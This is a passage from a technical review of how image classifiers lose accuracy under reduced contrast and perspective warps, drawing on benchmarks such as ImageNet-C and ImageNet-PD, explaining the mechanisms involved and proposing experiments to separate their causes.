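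Warps are harder because they don't add up as neatly. Tilting a picture twice is not the same as tilting it once by the sum of the angles, and interpolation softens the picture each time. A proof must sample many angles and also bound how much the picture can change between them, which takes longer and weakens the guarantee. Camera-motion smoothing applies the vote to small movements of the camera through a real scene. It can cover true changes of viewpoint, in which near objects hide distant ones, but the program needs a three-dimensional model of the scene to produce the random views, and labelled ImageNet photographs don't come with one.

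## How accuracy falls as contrast changes

Image classifiers tested so far usually keep much of their accuracy until contrast has fallen by more than half, then lose most of the remaining accuracy over the next few halvings. A plot of accuracy against the contrast factor is nearly flat at first and then drops steeply as contrast falls. The same results slope more gently when each step on the axis halves the contrast, and the curves for weaker networks then have almost no flat section.

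### The first curves

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested VGG-16, GoogLeNet, VGG-CNN-S and a version of AlexNet on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each category. Dodge and Karam blended each picture with a grey one, lowering the contrast from full to none in steps of 0.1, and published the accuracies as graphs. They concluded that the networks were resilient to contrast loss and much more sensitive to blur and noise, with VGG-16 holding up best.

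That conclusion depends partly on the strengths they chose. Six of their eleven contrast factors lie between 1 and 0.5, and the lowest above zero is 0.1. A classifier that lost 10 points of accuracy each time α halved would lose only 1.5 points between α = 1 and α = 0.9, but 10 points between 0.2 and 0.1. The comparison with blur also lacks a common severity scale.

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested people and networks on the same task, with contrast as low as 1% of the original. They used greyscale pictures from 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair, and faded them towards mid-grey. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patterned noise image that cut short further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

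| Contrast left | Halvings | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 91–94% | 91–94% | 84% | 91–94% |
| 30% | 1.7 | 89.9% | 81.7% | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 17.5% | about 6% | about 6% | about 6% |

The middle row gives the results for noise-free pictures from a separate experiment on noise, in which every picture had 30% contrast before any noise was added. People judged the noise-free pictures in between very noisy ones, which may have lowered their score.

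VGG-16's accuracy has a clear plateau, falling by at most four points when 70% of the contrast is removed. AlexNet loses 14 points over the same range, or about 8 each time the contrast is halved, so its accuracy is already falling well before the steep part of the curve. The broad categories probably help keep the plateau level, because a network that can no longer distinguish two breeds of dog is still correct if it answers "dog".

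The file format determined whether people or networks did better at very low contrast. With losslessly saved pictures, VGG-16 was more accurate than people at 1% and 3% contrast. Saving the pictures as JPEG files lowered its accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the eight contrast levels, compared with 2.7 for people and 1.6 for AlexNet. VGG-16 seems to have used faint detail that compression removes.

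In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People were more robust than all three networks, but their lead was small for contrast, much smaller than for noise or blur. Three people each saw 160 pictures at every contrast level, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points when accuracy is near 50%, so a small lead at a single level could be due to chance. They also saw each small picture only briefly, in a dark room, and people would probably do better with more time.

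*Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*, a 2021 follow-up from the same research group, tested newer networks, including vision transformers and networks trained on far more pictures. The best networks matched or beat people's quick judgements on most of the paper's distorted datasets, so the human lead found in 2018 applies to the networks of that time.

### Whether the cliff is real

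*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports Inception v3's accuracy at each of the five ImageNet-C contrast factors. The network received the images directly, without JPEG compression. These accuracies can be used to check the shape of the curve. The table divides each loss of accuracy by the size of the contrast step, measured in two ways.

| Step in α | Points lost | Points per tenth of the original contrast | Points per halving |
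|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| 0.1 to 0.05 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 21.0 |

When contrast is reduced in steps of a tenth of the original, accuracy falls almost nine times as much in the last step as in the first. The drop per halving of contrast only doubles, then shrinks as accuracy approaches zero, so the steep final drop comes mostly from plotting contrast on a linear axis. Plotted by halvings, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, as one would expect if each picture had its own lowest recognisable contrast and these limits varied widely between pictures. Accuracy at a given α would then be the share of pictures whose limit lies below α.

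This network's accuracy falls to 50%, the threshold severity, at α ≈ 0.18. On the saved JPEG files of ImageNet-C, it does so at a milder reduction, α ≈ 0.25. The mildest factor in ImageNet-C is 0.4, too low to tell whether accuracy stays level at first as contrast falls. The 2017 results at 30% contrast suggest that it does for some networks and not for others.

### The ImageNet-C record

Hendrycks and Dietterich average each of seven networks' contrast errors over the five levels and report the results as corruption errors, scaled so that AlexNet's is 100. Removing this scaling gives the error rates below, rounded to whole numbers where necessary.

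| Network | Clean error | Mean error on contrast | Rise in points | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 85.3% | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 84% | 42 | 98 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 74% | 43 | 86 | 102 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 67% | 36 | 78 | 87 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 69% | 41 | 80 | 98 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 63% | 37 | 74 | 89 |
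| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 61% | 37 | 71 | 89 |

ResNet-50's corruption error of 71 means that it makes 71% as many mistakes on low-contrast pictures as AlexNet. Its relative corruption error of 89 means that lowering the contrast adds 89% as many mistakes for ResNet-50 as for AlexNet. The first figure is lower because ResNet-50 is also more accurate on clean pictures. Its error rate is about 20 points lower than AlexNet's on clean pictures and about 24 points lower on low-contrast ones, so less than 5 points of its lead come from losing less accuracy when contrast falls.

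ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy on the faded pictures, about twice AlexNet's 26%. Across all seven networks, clean error varies by almost 20 percentage points, but the increase in error under fading varies by only about 7, so most of the progress on low-contrast pictures came from better classification in general.

AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points, to 56.5%, on the brightness images. This does not show that contrast loss is harder in general, because the brightness and contrast corruptions are not equally severe at each level.

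### Why fading changes the answer

In principle, a network could ignore contrast completely. Each unit in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The last step is known as a ReLU. Suppose that all the biases are zero. Multiplying the input $z$ by a positive factor α then multiplies every sum in the first layer by α, and the negative sums still become zeros. The same happens in each later layer, so every category's score also grows or shrinks by α:

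$$s_k(\alpha z) = \alpha\, s_k(z).$$

The category with the highest score stays the same. Only the network's confidence changes, because the usual formula for confidence depends on the differences between scores. If two categories score 8 and 6, the network's confidence in the first over the second is 88%. At α = 0.25 the scores are 2 and 1.5, and the confidence falls to 62%. In Dodge and Karam's sample pictures, confidence in the correct category fell in all four networks as image quality declined.

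Real networks depart from this ideal in several ways. The first concerns the grey towards which the picture fades. If the picture fades towards a grey $m$, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the training mean and standard deviation used to normalise it, the network receives

$$z' = \alpha z + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{m-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

The second term is zero only if $m$ equals the training average. For example, if the training pictures have a mean of 116 and a standard deviation of 58, a dark picture with a mean of 60 and an RMS contrast of 30 has a mean of −0.97 and a contrast of 0.52 after normalisation. Fading it towards its own mean with α = 0.1 leaves the mean at −0.97 but reduces the contrast to 0.05. An edge detector whose weights add up to zero is unaffected by the mean, but other units respond to it. Many networks also pad the picture with zeros, which creates a step of 0.97 along its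 border, far stronger than anything left inside it.

Geirhos and colleagues largely avoided this offset by excluding very dark and very bright pictures and fading the rest towards mid-grey, which is close to the average of their collection. ImageNet-C fades each picture towards its own average colour, so its dark and bright pictures keep a large offset. This difference may explain some of the variation between published contrast results.

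Biases also keep a unit's output from scaling in proportion to contrast. Suppose that a unit's weighted sum is 3 on a clean picture and its bias is −1, so that its output is 2. At α = 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the output is 0.5. Once α falls to one-third, the output is zero. A unit with a positive bias still produces an output on a blank picture. As the picture fades, the scores depend more on the biases and less on the picture's content, and they approach the scores for uniform grey.

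This would explain why, at low contrast, all three networks in the 2017 experiment gave most of their answers from a few categories, while people still spread their guesses over all 16. Geirhos and colleagues found the same difference a year later, and the categories the networks chose most often changed from one distortion to another. If every picture fades to nearly the same grey, a network dominated by its biases will give nearly all of them the same answer.

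### Stored and fresh statistics

Batch normalisation, a standard part of many networks since 2015, rescales the values inside a network. For each channel it computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. During training, the program computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of pictures. At test time it normally uses stored averages from training instead. These do not change when the picture fades, so the whole operation amounts to a fixed scaling and a fixed bias, and it gives no protection against contrast loss.

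Fresh statistics would give that protection. If all the values reaching a channel shrink by α, their mean becomes $\alpha\mu$ and their standard deviation $\alpha\sigma$, so

$$\frac{\alpha z-\alpha\mu}{\alpha\sigma}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Normalization cancels the contrast factor. It also cancels a constant offset shared by all the values, because the offset moves the mean by the same amount. With statistics from a whole batch, this works only if every picture has the same contrast factor and offset. Computing the statistics separately for each picture removes this requirement, but it also erases natural differences in contrast that may help identify the subject. Neither method can recover detail lost to rounding.

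Vision transformers recompute a similar normalisation for every patch of every image. But they usually add a bias and a position embedding to each patch before the first normalisation, and neither shrinks as contrast falls. At very low contrast, the position embeddings can outweigh the image content, so the normalisation should protect transformers only partly.

The two versions of VGG-19, with and without batch normalisation, provide a first test of this account. If it is right, batch normalisation should give no particular advantage on contrast, because its statistics are stored. As expected, it lowered the contrast corruption error from 80 to 74, but it lowered the average over all 15 corruptions slightly more, by 7.3. It also lowered the clean error by 1.8 points. The normalised network seems to be better all round, perhaps because it trained better, and not especially tolerant of fading.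 This evidence is weak because it comes from only one trained copy of each version.

In *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Schneider and colleagues (2020) recomputed a ResNet-50's batch normalization statistics on the corrupted pictures, without changing its weights or using any labels. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 62.2. This large gain supports the idea that using statistics from the training images causes many of the mistakes. But the figure averages over all 15 corruptions, so it doesn't measure how much of the accuracy lost to contrast changes can be recovered. All the pictures in each batch also shared one corruption at one level, which is the easiest case. The gain would be smaller for a camera that takes one picture in fog and the next in sunshine.

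Hendrycks and Dietterich equalised the contrast of pictures before they reached the network. This brought a much smaller gain, from 76.7 to 74.5, even with five more rounds of training on the equalised pictures. Geirhos and colleagues say the human visual system does something similar, adjusting its response according to the average contrast nearby. They suggested building such a mechanism into networks, and also the simpler remedy of training on pictures with many different contrasts.

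The simpler remedy, training on low-contrast pictures, works well. In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on one type of distortion, with strengths drawn from the same levels as in the test. Each network, including the one trained on reduced contrast, far outperformed people on its own distortion. A network with biases and stored statistics can therefore learn to cope with faded pictures. The mechanism above explains why ordinary training does not teach this, since Geirhos and colleagues note that almost all the training pictures had full contrast. Training on one distortion did not generally help with others, and sometimes made performance on them worse.

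### Training on noise can make contrast worse

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) examines networks trained with random noise and networks trained on adversarial attacks. Both kinds of training made the networks more robust to noise and some types of blur, but less robust to fog and contrast changes.

Without JPEG compression, the Inception v3 network trained on noise falls to 50% accuracy at α ≈ 0.22 and the ordinary one at 0.18, a difference of about 0.3 halvings of contrast. JPEG compression has a larger effect on the ordinary network, which then falls to 50% half a halving sooner.

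Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off in terms of frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). Most of the variation in a photograph is in the low frequencies, while random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so the noise overwhelms fine texture first. A network trained on noisy images therefore relies less on fine texture and more on broad patterns. This helps with corruptions that mainly disturb the high frequencies but makes the network more vulnerable to those that disturb the low ones.

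Contrast loss belongs to the second group. The difference between a faded picture and the original is

$$x'-x=(\alpha-1)(x-m),$$

a scaled copy of the photograph without its reference grey. It therefore has the photograph's own mix of frequencies, mostly low ones.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because fading weakens all frequencies by the same factor, so a network that relied only on broad patterns would still receive them in the right proportions. A second explanation also fits the results. To cope with noise, a network must learn to ignore patterns too weak to stand out from it, and the real patterns in a faded picture are that weak. Adding a broad, smooth shadow to a full-contrast photograph could help distinguish the two explanations. If the frequency explanation is right, noise training should make the shadow more harmful. The second explanation gives no reason to expect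 this, since the photograph's own patterns are as strong as before.

Most contrast tests fade a clean photograph, along with any noise in it. In real fog, a camera's sensor noise does not fade with the scene. Geirhos and colleagues came closer to that situation in their 2017 noise experiment, where they added noise after reducing the contrast to 30%. Random brightness changes of up to a tenth of the full range in either direction cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.9% to 44.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%, while people's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. A network's accuracy may therefore hold steady over a much wider range of contrast on cleanly faded pictures than on real hazy ones.

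### Recent results and raised contrast

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) had four classifiers label corrupted pictures to produce realistic labelling mistakes. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide and fall into ten categories. The classifiers were two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP, a vision-language model that learned from pictures paired with captions. At the strongest contrast level, the four gave wrong labels 47.3% of the time on average.

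At α = 0.15, the strongest contrast reduction for pictures of this size, contrast is halved about 2.7 times. Average accuracy was then about 53%, compared with 10% for guessing. Other corruptions caused far more errors. A medium level of frosted-glass blur gave an error rate of 64.6%, and rates across the benchmark's 45 settings ranged from 8.3% to 75.0%. The 47.3% error rate for contrast is an average over four classifiers, so it can't show whether CLIP did better than the rest. The architectures date from 2022 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

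Islam and colleagues also looked at what kind of mistakes fading causes. In one example, a dog's fur, snout and ears fade until only the outline is left, and the dog starts to look like a black cat. At the mildest contrast level, the classifiers' uncertainty was also among the closest to that of people labelling the original pictures, so mild fading seems to make classifiers uncertain about roughly the same categories as people.

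Dodge and Karam, Geirhos and colleagues, and ImageNet-C all test contrast only up to α = 1, so none of them measures accuracy at raised contrast. A network without biases would keep its answer at α = 2, as it does at α = 0.5, as long as no pixels clipped. In an ordinary network, the biases matter less as contrast rises, so the scores move away from those for uniform grey, and doubling the contrast may therefore do less harm than halving it. But the network learned its weights and biases together, and higher contrast may activate units that a bias normally keeps inactive, which could still cause errors. Clipping could also cause errors.

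A tester can separate these two causes by raising the contrast of floating-point images twice, once with clipping and once without. If accuracy falls only with clipping, the lost detail caused the drop. If it falls in both cases, the network itself handles strong contrast poorly.

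## How accuracy falls as perspective changes

Even a very small tilt can change a classifier's answer, and a stronger warp lowered the accuracy of 14 widely used networks by 5 to 23 percentage points. There are fewer published results for perspective than for contrast, and most cover only one strength, so the relationship between warp strength and accuracy is less certain. The available results suggest that accuracy falls faster as the warp grows stronger, and that training on warped pictures recovers most of the loss.

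### Changes of answer under small tilts

Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how often a network's prediction changes from one frame of an ImageNet-P tilt sequence to the next. AlexNet's prediction changed 7.05% of the time. They report the other networks' figures as a percentage of AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's score of 57 corresponds to about 4.0%. The table lists these scores as frequencies, along with the results for sequences in which the picture shifts by one pixel per frame.

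| Network | Clean error | Answer changes per tilt step | Answer changes per one-pixel slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

These figures measure stability and are a poor guide to accuracy at a given tilt, since a steady answer can be steadily wrong. They do limit how fast accuracy can fall, because it can't drop by more than the share of answers that change. If $FP_i$ is the share of answers that change at step $i$, the accuracy $A_j$ after $j$ steps therefore satisfies

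$$|A_j - A_0| \le \sum_{i=1}^{j} FP_i.$$

If ResNet-50 changes 4% of its answers at every step, its accuracy after five steps can differ from its clean accuracy by at most 20 points. After 19 steps this limit is 76 points, which equals its clean accuracy. A full sequence has at least 30 steps, so by the end the limit doesn't rule out any level of accuracy.

All five networks' predictions changed more often when the image shifted by one pixel than when it tilted by one step. A shift doesn't alter shapes, so much of the instability under small tilts may come from movement rather than perspective. The comparison is rough because a tilt moves different parts of the image by different amounts.

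### Fourteen networks on ImageNet-PD

The Möbius warp of ImageNet-PD is much stronger, moving the corners by roughly 20% to 31% of the image's width. Chhipa and colleagues tested 14 networks on all eight subsets, which combine four directions with two border treatments. The table shows nine of the networks, with accuracy averaged over the four directions.

| Network | Clean | Black border | Repeated edge pixels | Points lost with black border |
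|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 37.3% | 41.4% | 19.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 14.3 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 58.1% | 58.2% | 14.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.9% | 63.3% | 12.2 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 54.3% | 56.0% | 23.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 11.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.7% | 74.2% | 71.4% | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.6% | 66.7% | 67.6% | 13.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 7.0 |

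The two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, lost the least accuracy. EfficientNet-B2 is almost as accurate as ViT-B/16 on clean pictures but lost twice as much. Training may explain part of the difference, because developers usually train vision transformers with heavier augmentation than older convolutional networks, often including random shears and rotations.

The benchmark tests only one strength, so the shape of each network's performance curve is unknown. ResNet-50's 63.9% fits either a steady decline from 76.1% or a curve that stays level until the corners have moved by 15% and then drops sharply. These curves would lead to very different advice about how far a camera may tilt. A single strength also gives little information about threshold severity, because AlexNet has fallen below 50% by this strength and the other 13 networks have not, but the point at which each network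 crosses 50% is unknown.

### Border and direction

If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, the warp leaves between 12% and 16% of the frame empty. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due to the empty border. *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (2022), which also tests classifiers on warped pictures, avoids this problem by interpolating the missing pixels, because holes are expected to create false features in a convolutional network.

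If neither border fill helps a classifier, the worse one must lower accuracy by at least the difference between their results. For AlexNet, the black fill accounts for at least 4.1 of the 19.3 points lost, or about a fifth. For ViT-L/16, repeated pixels account for at least 2.8 of the 8.3 points lost with that fill, or about a third. For ResNet-50, the minimum is only 0.6 points. The border's true effect could be larger, because two equally harmful fills would show no difference.

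The border also affects which viewing direction seems hardest. The bottom view gave the lowest accuracy for 10 of the 14 networks when the borders were black, but the top view did for 10 of the 14 when the borders were filled with repeated pixels. This may be because repeating a row of sky gives a smooth fill, while repeating a row of grass or gravel gives streaks. A tester who used only one fill could easily mistake the border's effect for that of the viewing direction.

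Left and right views should be about equally hard, because photographs have no consistent difference between left and right and developers usually mirror training pictures at random. With black borders, each network's accuracy on the two views differed by no more than one point. The results with repeated pixels are less reliable, because Chhipa and colleagues give two figures for the standard ResNet-50 on the right view, 63.6% in one table and 66.1% in another. That gap is far larger than the sampling error for 50,000 pictures.

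### Curves with several strengths

*On the robustness of self-supervised representations for multi-view object classification* (2022) comes closer to a performance curve, applying homographies at four increasing strengths, from 0.2 to 0.8, to images from common classification datasets. The networks' weights stay fixed, and only a simple final layer learns the categories. All but one of the networks in the table below were trained on unlabelled images, using DINO, SwAV, Barlow Twins or MoCo v2.

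| Network | Strength 0.2 | Second strength | Third strength | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 91.0% | 88.8% | 81.4% | 65.8% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 89.6% | 87.2% | 78.7% | 61.9% |
| Double-width ResNet-50, SwAV | 90.1% | 85.7% | 72.6% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins | 85.7% | 83.2% | 73.0% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 79.9% | 77.2% | 66.6% | 48.0% |

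Every network loses more accuracy at each step in perspective strength than at the one before, so the curves steepen. The vision transformer trained with labels, for example, loses 2.3 points, then 7.3, then 15.7. The strengths are not angles, however, and spacing them differently on the axis could straighten the curves or bend them further.

SwAV is slightly ahead of the DINO transformer at the mildest strength but seven points behind at the strongest, so testing at a single strength would not have shown the change in ranking.

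The results also include a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, which allows a better comparison of architectures than ImageNet-PD does. Between the first and third strengths, the DINO transformer lost 11 points and the DINO ResNet-50 lost 21. Since both used DINO, the difference is more likely to come from the architecture, although some training details may have differed.

Perspective changes can lower accuracy even on simple images such as handwritten digits. *Privacy-Enhancing Optical Embeddings for Lensless Classification* (Bezzam, Vetterli and Simeoni, 2022) mainly studies cameras without lenses, but it also tests simulated images from a camera with an ordinary lens. On those images, a small fully connected network classified 98.4% of the untransformed digits correctly. With random perspective warps applied to both the training and the test digits, its accuracy was 85.1%. Random changes of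 size lowered accuracy by the same amount, while random rotations lowered it only to about 95%.

The network's training data included warped digits, but its accuracy still fell by 13 points. A fully connected network gives every pixel its own weights, so it has to learn to recognize a stroke separately in each position. The digits were also only 24 by 32 pixels, so they had little detail to lose. Bezzam and colleagues tested only one range of warps, so their result is again a single data point.

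The closest evidence for current models comes from vision-language models. Saxena and colleagues tested four families on two sets of questions, one that depends heavily on the picture and one that demands more reasoning. Accuracy fell most, by up to 34 percentage points, under geometric distortions and resampling, in which a program redraws a picture on a different pixel grid. Elastic distortion and upsampling were among the worst cases. They conclude that the models understand content well but are spatially fragile.

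Elastic distortion does not simulate a new viewpoint, so a model could fail on it and still classify a tilted view correctly. No full curve of accuracy against tilt angle appears to have been published for a classifier or vision-language model from 2025 or 2026. The networks in the tables above are older, so their accuracies should not be used as estimates for current models.

### What training on warped pictures gains and costs

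Chhipa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, applying their warp to a different share of the training pictures for each network. The table compares clean accuracy with average accuracy on the four black-border subsets.

| Share of training pictures warped | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on warped pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 63.9% | 12.2 points |
| 20% | 76.1% | 72.5% | 3.6 points |
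| 60% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 2.9 points |
| 80% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 3.4 points |
| 100% | 74.1% | 71.8% | 2.3 points |

Warping one in five training pictures gave most of the gain and did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Warping all of them lowered clean accuracy by two points and gave lower accuracy on warped pictures than a mixture did. It also produced the smallest gap between clean and warped accuracy, so a tester who reported only that gap would recommend the wrong network.

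The effect of training with the warp on clean accuracy depends on the training method. Chhipa and colleagues also added the warp to SimCLR and DINO, two methods that learn from unlabelled pictures, and then trained only a final layer to name the categories. With SimCLR, accuracy on warped pictures rose from 35.1% to 50.3% and clean accuracy stayed at about 60%. With DINO and a small vision transformer, accuracy on warped pictures rose from 46.1% to 60.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.4%. Without the added warp in training, the DINO transformer had lost 28 points on warped pictures, compared with 7 for ViT-B/16. A vision transformer's robustness to perspective therefore depends on how it is trained.

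Other kinds of augmentation helped much less. Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on warped pictures by 3.3 points. Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training picture, raised it by only 0.5 points. Since Cutout trains the network on pictures with missing regions, its small gain is weak evidence that missing regions were not the main difficulty.

A follow-up from an overlapping research group replaces the Möbius warp with a logarithm. Chippa, Chhipa and colleagues (2024), in *LCM*, move each point $z$, written as a complex number, to $\log(kz + c)$. With $c$ set to 1 and the result divided by $k$, the new warp is very close to the old one. For small $z$,

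$$\frac{z}{1+az} = z - az^2 + a^2z^3 - \dots, \qquad \frac{\log(1+kz)}{k} = z - \frac{k}{2}z^2 + \frac{k^2}{3}z^3 - \dots,$$

where $a$ is the Möbius warp's strength. The first two terms agree if $k = 2a$. For $a = 0.2$ and a picture 224 pixels wide, the two warps then place each corner within about seven pixels of the same position.

A ResNet-50 trained with the logarithmic warp scored 76.2% on clean pictures and averaged 72.7% on the black-border subsets, nearly the same as with the Möbius warp. Clean accuracy again fell, to 74.3%, when the warp was applied to every training picture. Chippa and colleagues say the logarithmic warp's main advantages are fewer parameters and less computation. The reduction in computation is modest, from 0.24 to 0.22 seconds per picture, and Chhipa and colleagues had already fixed all but one of the Möbius warp's parameters.

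Both sets of networks trained on warps almost identical to those in the test. The gains therefore show that a network can learn to handle this distortion, but not that it would handle a true homography equally well. Chippa and colleagues note that real perspective does not preserve angles, whereas both of their warps do. Testing the trained networks on ordinary tilts at several angles would show how much of the gain carries over.

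### Why accuracy falls

One likely cause is that warped pictures contain shapes the network has rarely seen. The training results support this, because ResNet-50's gap shrank from 12.2 to 2.9 points even though training restored no lost detail to the test pictures. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliarity rather than missing detail. But the warped pictures also had unfamiliar borders and blur, so the result does not show that shape in particular was the cause.

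Tilting a picture by an angle $\theta$ narrows it by a factor of about $\cos\theta$ and makes parallel lines converge. Training may already prepare networks for the narrowing, because the usual random crops for ImageNet change a picture's proportions by ratios between 3:4 and 4:3. This range covers uniform narrowing for tilts up to about 41°, where $\cos\theta = 0.75$. Ordinary training does not usually make parallel lines converge, so convergence is more likely than narrowing to reduce accuracy at moderate angles.

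The far side also loses detail because it occupies fewer pixels. For the 50° camera and a 224-pixel picture, a small region at the middle of the far edge keeps about 60% of its pixels at 20°, 35% at 40° and 18% at 60°. The near side grows, but enlarging adds no detail unless the program starts from a larger photograph. The far side's loss of detail should matter little at small angles and much more at large ones, which fits the steepening curves. It should matter most when the object's distinguishing features lie on that side.

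Saxena and colleagues found large drops in accuracy under upsampling, which is evidence that resampling alone can cause errors. On ImageNet-PD, Inception v3 lost 23.0 points, while ResNet-101, whose clean accuracy is within 0.1 points of Inception v3's, lost 11.9. Inception v3 and EfficientNet-B2 normally take pictures 299 and 288 pixels wide, while the other networks in the table take 224. If the benchmark's stored pictures are smaller than these two networks' normal input sizes, the program had to enlarge them, and the extra blur could explain some of the difference.

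Accuracy may also fall because a change in perspective alters how the picture lines up with the network's grid. A convolutional network usually scans a picture with a stride greater than one, meaning that it skips positions. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches at fixed positions. In both cases, moving an edge by a few pixels can change which values the network combines. The one-pixel slides in ImageNet-P show that such small shifts can change a network's answer even when shapes stay the same.

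However, alignment with the network's grid probably explains changes in answers better than it explains the fall in accuracy. Photographers do not line up their subjects with the grid, so an upright picture has no special alignment to lose, and a small shift should correct about as many answers as it makes wrong. A tilt could still do more harm than a shift because it moves different parts of the picture by different amounts. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 lose little accuracy, which suggests that fixed patches are not a major weakness in themselves.

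An experiment with four versions of each photograph could separate these causes. All four should show the same part of the photograph, without an empty border. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| Version | What differs from the upright picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Nothing | 76% |
| Narrowed by $\cos 40°$ | Width | 75% |
| Tilted by 40°, then straightened | Detail on the far side | 73% |
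| Tilted by 40° | Width, detail, convergence and alignment | 64% |

Straightening applies the inverse homography, which restores the shapes but not the lost detail. In the example, the tilt lowers accuracy by 12 points. Narrowing accounts for about one point and lost detail for about three, which leaves about eight for convergence and alignment. Spatial transformer networks, a design from 2015, attempt something similar to straightening inside the classifier. One part of the network estimates a warp and applies it before the rest classifies the image.

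To separate the effects of alignment and convergence, the tester can shift each picture by 16 random amounts of up to 32 pixels and take the network's most frequent answer. Suppose this raises accuracy from 76% to 77% on upright pictures and from 64% to 67% on tilted ones. The extra two-point gain on tilted pictures would be a rough estimate of the effect of alignment, leaving six points for convergence. This estimate assumes that the effects are additive, which may not hold at large angles, where lost detail could make an unfamiliar shape even harder to recognise.

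The tester can check the result by training a second copy of the network on straightened pictures and a third on tilted ones. The straightened pictures have the same loss of detail but normal shapes. If convergence is the main cause, the copy trained on straightened pictures should still do poorly on tilted pictures, while the copy trained on tilted pictures should recover most of the lost accuracy. If both copies recover equally well, blur was the greater problem.

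## Whether the results carry over to other transforms and to real photographs

Classifiers that tolerate low contrast are not especially likely to tolerate perspective warps, and good accuracy on artificially altered images is only weak evidence of good accuracy on new photographs. Moving the camera around an object reveals sides of it that warping a flat image cannot produce, and changing the exposure adds noise and clipping as well as changing the contrast. If accuracy stays steady as a transform gets stronger, that may also only mean that the classifier's training images included the same transform.

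### Whether robustness to contrast extends to warps

The overlapping score of Laugros and colleagues, which shows whether training on one corruption also helps with another, comes from three networks with the same architecture: $m_0$, trained on clean pictures, and $m_1$ and $m_2$, trained partly on pictures with corruption 1 and corruption 2. For a network $m$ and a corruption $c$, let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by the clean accuracy. The score is

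$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{m_0}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{m_0}}+\frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{m_0}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{m_0}}\right)\right\}.$$

The left-hand fraction is the gain on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1, divided by the gain on corruption 2 from training on corruption 2 itself. The other fraction is the same with the two corruptions swapped.

In an invented example, a network trained on clean pictures keeps 60% of its accuracy under fading and 70% under tilt. Training on faded pictures raises these figures to 90% and 71%, and training on tilted pictures raises them to 66% and 90%. Under tilt, the gain from fading training is 0.01/0.20 = 0.05 of the gain from tilt training. Under fading, the gain from tilt training is 0.06/0.30 = 0.20 of the gain from fading training. The score is the average of these two fractions, 0.125. Both fractions are worth reporting,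 because the average doesn't show that tilt training helps more with fading than fading training helps with tilt.

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions. The eight that overlapped most with the rest were the three kinds of noise, the four kinds of blur, and pixelation. Contrast and elastic distortion were among the other seven. Four published training methods lowered the mean corruption error by 10 to 22 points on the first eight but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven. A network's ImageNet-C average can therefore improve a lot without a comparable gain on contrast.

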